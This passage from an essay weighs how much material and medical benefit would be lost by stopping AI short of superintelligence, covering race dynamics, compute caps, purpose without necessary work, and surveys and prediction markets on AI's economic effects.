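Many supporters of stopping believe that they would give up very little. *A song for a better future with AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that specialised tools like AlphaFold could achieve almost everything AGI could. For material goods, this is at least partly testable. With a curvature of 2 or 3, the value of consumption has a ceiling, so one can calculate how far each level would take people towards it:

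| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Share of the greatest possible gain, curvature 2 | Share, curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (full cognitive automation, nobody changes jobs) | 41% | 65% |
| 2.8 (full cognitive automation, everyone moves) | 64% | 87% |
| 10 (robots do most physical work) | 90% | 99% |

On these assumptions, superintelligence would provide at most a tenth of the material benefit. This result does not hold with logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, so going from ten times today's consumption to a hundred times would be worth as much as going from today's level to ten times. A tenth would also be too low if superintelligence invented goods as different from today's as a smartphone is from a horse.

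Aguirre's tools would not have to do every task either. If they did nine tenths of mental work for free and people did the rest, output would rise to between 1.6 and 2.4 times today's level, assuming σ is 0.5 and mental work makes up 40 percent of costs. That increase is more than four fifths of the gain from automating all mental work, because physical work would be the main limit in both cases. If tools and robots did nine tenths of all work, measured by cost, output could rise tenfold even if nobody changed jobs, though the cost of land and materials would reduce the gain.

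It is much less clear that specialised tools could do nine tenths of mental work. AlphaFold is an unusual success in a field with a well-defined problem and decades of data. Progress in programming and mathematics since 2023 has come mainly from general models. An accountant also does hundreds of small tasks a week for which nobody will build a specialised tool. The claim is more convincing if the tools can include general models, with limits on how independently they act.

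The case for stopping short of superintelligence is weakest in medicine. In Bostrom's example, superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If medicine from lesser AI added 20 years, stopping there would give people only 1.5 percent of the possible gain in lifespan. For someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, discounting future years by 3 percent a year would raise that share to about 45 percent. Anyone who believes that only superintelligence can stop ageing should therefore reject the claim that most of the benefit comes before superintelligence. But the 1,400 years are an assumption, and slower research might reach the same treatments later. For cheap goods and ordinary diseases, the claim holds fairly well.

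### Competition and the cost of waiting

A company or country that stopped would have to trust its rivals to stop too. Cowen expects political movements to try to slow AI down but doubts they can succeed for long, because AI work can move abroad and a more productive technology is hard to keep out of a market. Many American politicians and business leaders see AGI as a race against China, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). The trillions of dollars at stake also make stopping harder, and Amodei called them a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, Quartz reports.

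Whether competition makes stopping impossible depends on what the rivals believe about the risk. Suppose that two countries have both reached three times today's consumption, and that superintelligence would take the country that built it to ten times but carry a 5 percent risk of killing everyone. With a curvature of 2, that gain justifies a risk of at most 3.4 percent, so neither should build it if the other has stopped. But if one continues, the other faces the 5 percent risk even if it stays out, and its people would also lose perhaps a fifth of the value of their lives under the rival's domination. Staying out would preserve 76 percent of the expected value of their lives, while joining the race would preserve about 85 percent if it raised the risk to 7 percent and gave the country an even chance of winning.

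It is therefore stable for both countries to stop or for both to race. This is more hopeful than if each would race whatever the other did, but it requires each government to believe in the danger and be able to check what the other is doing. A leader who cared mainly about power would also see a larger prize than the one in this example.

Regulators can currently check compliance with a cap on computing because advanced chips come from very few factories and large data centres are difficult to hide, but checking will get harder. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 400 in five years. A fixed cap would then permit systems it was meant to forbid, so regulators would have to keep lowering it or slow research into algorithms as well.

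Aguirre's precedents for stopping short of superintelligence, in Keep The Future Human, include government limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and eugenics. The nuclear example is the best. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Unlike nuclear weapons, however, each improvement in AI earns revenue for its owner. The precedents show that governments can refuse a powerful technology for decades, but not whether they could refuse one this profitable.

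The other reply is that people die while society waits. Bostrom regards natural mortality as a more fundamental risk than AI, according to Index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly*, and his estimate of the harm from delay supports only short pauses. This reply is weaker against proposals to keep using capable tools, since research on cancer and heart disease would continue during the pause. The deaths caused by stopping would be those that superintelligence could prevent and the tools could not. That number would still be very large if the tools cured most disease but did not treat ageing.

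### Purpose without necessary effort

Some people doubt that the most advanced utopias would be worth reaching even if they were safe. Kelly (2026) argues in *Protopia* that a world without problems would soon become boring and would stagnate, because friction drives progress. He prefers a future of small improvements that bring new problems. The philosopher Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, describes its subject as the "existentialist" threat from superintelligence, as opposed to the existential one.

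Bostrom calls losing one's job to a machine shallow redundancy, the milder form of this threat. Deep redundancy would also affect free time, because much of what people do for pleasure also has a practical purpose. *New Book Summary* gives shopping, exercise and learning as examples. A man who learns Italian to talk to his wife's parents may lose interest once an earpiece translates every word. He might still enjoy the language, but he would no longer need to learn it.

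Bostrom answers that much of what makes life good would survive. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. They could also belong to families and traditions in which it matters who does something. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions his idea that a friend could give someone the "gift of purpose" by needing them, personally, to do something. A machine, however capable, could not take over that task because the friend needs that particular person to do it.

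There is everyday evidence for this answer. People climb mountains that have cable cars, and they still play chess though computers are unbeatable at it. Work matters to many people partly because others expect them to do it. *Changing Identity* (2014), a study of German data by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though they had no job before or after. Retirement meant that nobody expected them to have one. However, a generation that was never needed could not look back on decades of being useful, as pensioners can.

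Kelly's objection also assumes that utopia would be free of problems, which Bostrom does not claim. Status would remain limited even with every technology that physics allows, and people would still fall in love with someone who loved somebody else. If machines did the research, progress would not depend on people's discomfort either. Other critics complain that Bostrom surveys possible answers without committing to one, and Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who says Bostrom runs out of time just as he reaches the question. That is a fair description of the book, though a single answer would hardly suit everyone. Arena Magazine argues instead that people who could redesign their minds would do so, and that a plastic utopia would soon be populated mostly by beings whose need for purpose we cannot guess.

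Cowen thinks none of this will be urgent for some time. He expects a "surfeit of meaning", because people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI, and he notes that electricity took 40 years to spread through the United States. He expects young people to work harder to avoid falling behind, and the extra leisure to come late in life. At 64, he does not expect to see it himself unless AI lengthens his life considerably. His account seems to describe the intermediate capability levels well, when other people still need one's work.

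Keeping human effort necessary is a weak reason by itself to stop short of superintelligence, though some people may count it as one. Hardly anyone would leave cancer uncured to give oncologists a purpose. A slower transition would at least give people time to find out which kinds of effort they miss.

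## What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree more about what people will get out of AI than about how capable it will become. Volunteers on Metaculus, a website that scores probability forecasts, have predicted which of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds will exist in 2050 (*Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?*, 2024). When 230 people had answered, Futurama stood at 27 percent, AI-Dystopia at 25 percent and Singularia at 20 percent.

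People can also bet play money on the same worlds in two small markets, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* The table compares these bets with the Metaculus forecast:

| World | Metaculus | Manifold, moderators judge | Manifold, author judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 25% | 9% | 9% |
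| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 17% | 7% | 30% |

Forecasters on Metaculus and in two Manifold markets put the combined chance of Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the worlds with superintelligence, at between 36 and 49 percent. They differ much more on whether superintelligence would be good for people. If it arrives, the chance of a good outcome is 55 percent on Metaculus, 84 percent in one Manifold market and 39 percent in the other.

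These numbers are weak evidence about 2050. Metaculus plans to settle its question on 1 January of that year, when someone will have to judge which scenario came true. Aaronson and Barak themselves expect disagreement about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, so forecasters have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the future. They will also have to wait decades to learn from their mistakes. Moderators will settle one Manifold market in 2150. Its description says that even 2050 may be too early for a correct answer, and that both dates are too late for anyone betting for profit. The other market's creator calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to use its odds as a guide when settling it. Betting on Paperclipalypse also offers no profit, because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened.

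The forecasts can also change quickly. On Metaculus, AI-Fizzle fell from 29.5 percent when 195 people had answered to 12 percent when 220 had. Progress in AI may explain some of that fall, but a forecast that moves so far with only 25 more participants is best read as the current mood of a small group.

### What American adults expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. Three quarters thought it would write routine business emails that well by 2030. Fewer expected it to match professionals by then at building and maintaining a software product (58 percent) or running a small online business without employees (52 percent). Opinion was most evenly split on Nobel-level scientific discoveries, with 39 percent expecting AI to make them by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never would.

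The other four questions were about how people would use AI at work and what would happen to the workers it displaced. Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs for their scenario model:

| In 2030 | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's present work that AI can affect | 44% | 20–59% | 30% |
| Share of that work where people use AI | 40% | 22–61% | 40% |
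| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 47% | 25–65% | 75% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 55% | 9–180% | 57% |
| Months for a displaced worker to find a new occupation | 8 | 5–20 | 6 |

When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was a GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI, close to the 8.3 percent in their substantial scenario. The median answers imply that AI takes part in 18 percent of all work, against 12 percent in the scenario, but respondents expect a person to stay involved in more of that work, so AI replaces people in 8 or 9 percent of work either way. The results also match partly because Korinek and colleagues kept the scenario's values for everything they did not ask about, such as how many new tasks appear for people.

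Americans are divided over how much AI will speed up the tasks that suit it best. About 30 percent expected no speedup, while 49 percent thought these tasks would take half as long or less. Only about a fifth gave answers in between, where the median lies. The middle half of the results for GDP runs from 3 to 19 percent. Fewer than a third of those surveyed answered all five questions, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest.

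### Growth if AI progresses rapidly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about growth directly in a survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate record of forecasting world events. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

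Everyone gave a main forecast, which took all possibilities into account, and further forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory, for no more than human labor costs today. That would make nearly full automation possible, though firms might be slow to adopt it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

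The median forecasts of yearly American growth were:

| Group | 2025–29, main forecast | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, main forecast | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, even with AI that could do most work. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), whom Karger and colleagues cite, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour.

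The economists expect rapid progress to make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. In the simple task model with σ at 0.5, making all mental work free would add at least 70 percent, even without robots. The economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and to ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons for a low figure in 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when firms would have had more than 15 years to put AI to use.

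The economists also expected ordinary households to get a fairly small share of the gain. In their median forecasts for 2050, rapid progress raises the typical household's yearly income by 7 percent, from about $93,000 to $100,000. The share of adults working or looking for work would be 55 percent, compared with 62 percent in early 2026. Life satisfaction would be 6.5 on a ten-point scale, slightly lower than the 6.7 in their main forecast.

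The public's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When Karger and colleagues asked for a growth rate, the median was 2.4 percent for 2025–29. Korinek and colleagues asked about AI and used an economic model to calculate growth from the answers, which gave roughly 3.6 percent over the same years, assuming 2 percent growth without AI. The surveys used different samples, but much of the gap probably comes from the method. Karger and colleagues displayed past growth rates prominently beside the question and say that this may have pulled forecasts towards those rates, whereas most of the respondents to Korinek and colleagues had never seen the model that produced the growth figure.

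### What divides the forecasters

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2025–29, about 84 percent of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which level AI will reach. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 40 percent of the variance.

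A rough calculation shows why disagreement about AI capabilities explains so little of the disagreement about growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20 percent or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7 percent. Since they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, that difference changes a forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. But the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a difference of 1.6 points.

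The result therefore depends on most of these economists' belief that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly. If someone expected full automation to bring 30 percent growth, their growth forecast would depend heavily on whether it arrived. Few such people took part, and only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey.

The scenarios are also broad. One economist may have pictured AI that barely fit the rapid scenario while another pictured superintelligence, so a disagreement about AI would be counted as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because people who departed from the scenario mostly assumed the same thing, better software and worse robots. That makes the answers more comparable, but it also suggests that some people were forecasting the effects of full cognitive automation without the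 scenario's capable robots. In the task models, the lack of those robots would make a large difference to growth.

Even so, the evidence favours Karger and colleagues over Cunningham. When AI experts and economists considered the same rapid scenario, their median forecasts for the late 2040s differed by 1.8 points. The survey of American adults also supports Karger and colleagues. Expectations of how much work AI can affect differ by a factor of three between the 25th and 75th percentiles, while expectations of the productivity gain differ by a factor of eleven on the model's logarithmic scale. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore settle only part of the argument about abundance.

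Forecasters could learn more by saying in advance how particular evidence would change their minds. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, who estimated the chance of much faster AI progress, and its effects on society, given hypothetical test results.

### Dates for full automation

In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), the median date for AI to outperform people at all tasks was 2047, but the median date for automating all occupations was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Because they are almost 70 years apart, neither deserves much weight.

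The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI progress, expects faster change. In early 2026 its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The milestone is well short of full cognitive automation, and even further from machines that could build a house.

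### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do, especially in mathematics and programming. In 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament the same year, superforecasters put the chance of a similar event at 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

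Yudkowsky's predicted probability of the result was at least twice Christiano's and about seven times the superforecasters'. That is a reason to trust him somewhat more on similar questions, but one competition is not enough to tell who is better at forecasting AI in general.

The slow scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey may also be too cautious about software. In that scenario, AI completes half of day-long freelance programming jobs in 2030, but in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, which are tidier than freelance work. Robots that unload dishwashers may take longer. In February 2026, another expert panel thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger and colleagues' participants did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

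Forecasts of AI's practical effects have more often been too high than too low. Hospitals still need radiologists ten years after Hinton's warning, Tesla built far fewer robots than it had planned, and GATE's projection of 23 percent growth in the world economy in 2027 is almost certainly wrong. These well-known mistakes are not a representative sample of forecasts, but they suggest caution about assuming that new AI abilities will quickly increase output.

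Data for the rest of the decade will test the economists' forecasts more directly. In their median forecasts, American growth had only a 10 percent chance of averaging more than 4 percent a year in 2025–29, or more than 5.5 percent if AI progressed rapidly. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario implies an average of about 3.6 percent, which would surprise few of the economists, and the extreme scenario implies about 7.6 percent.
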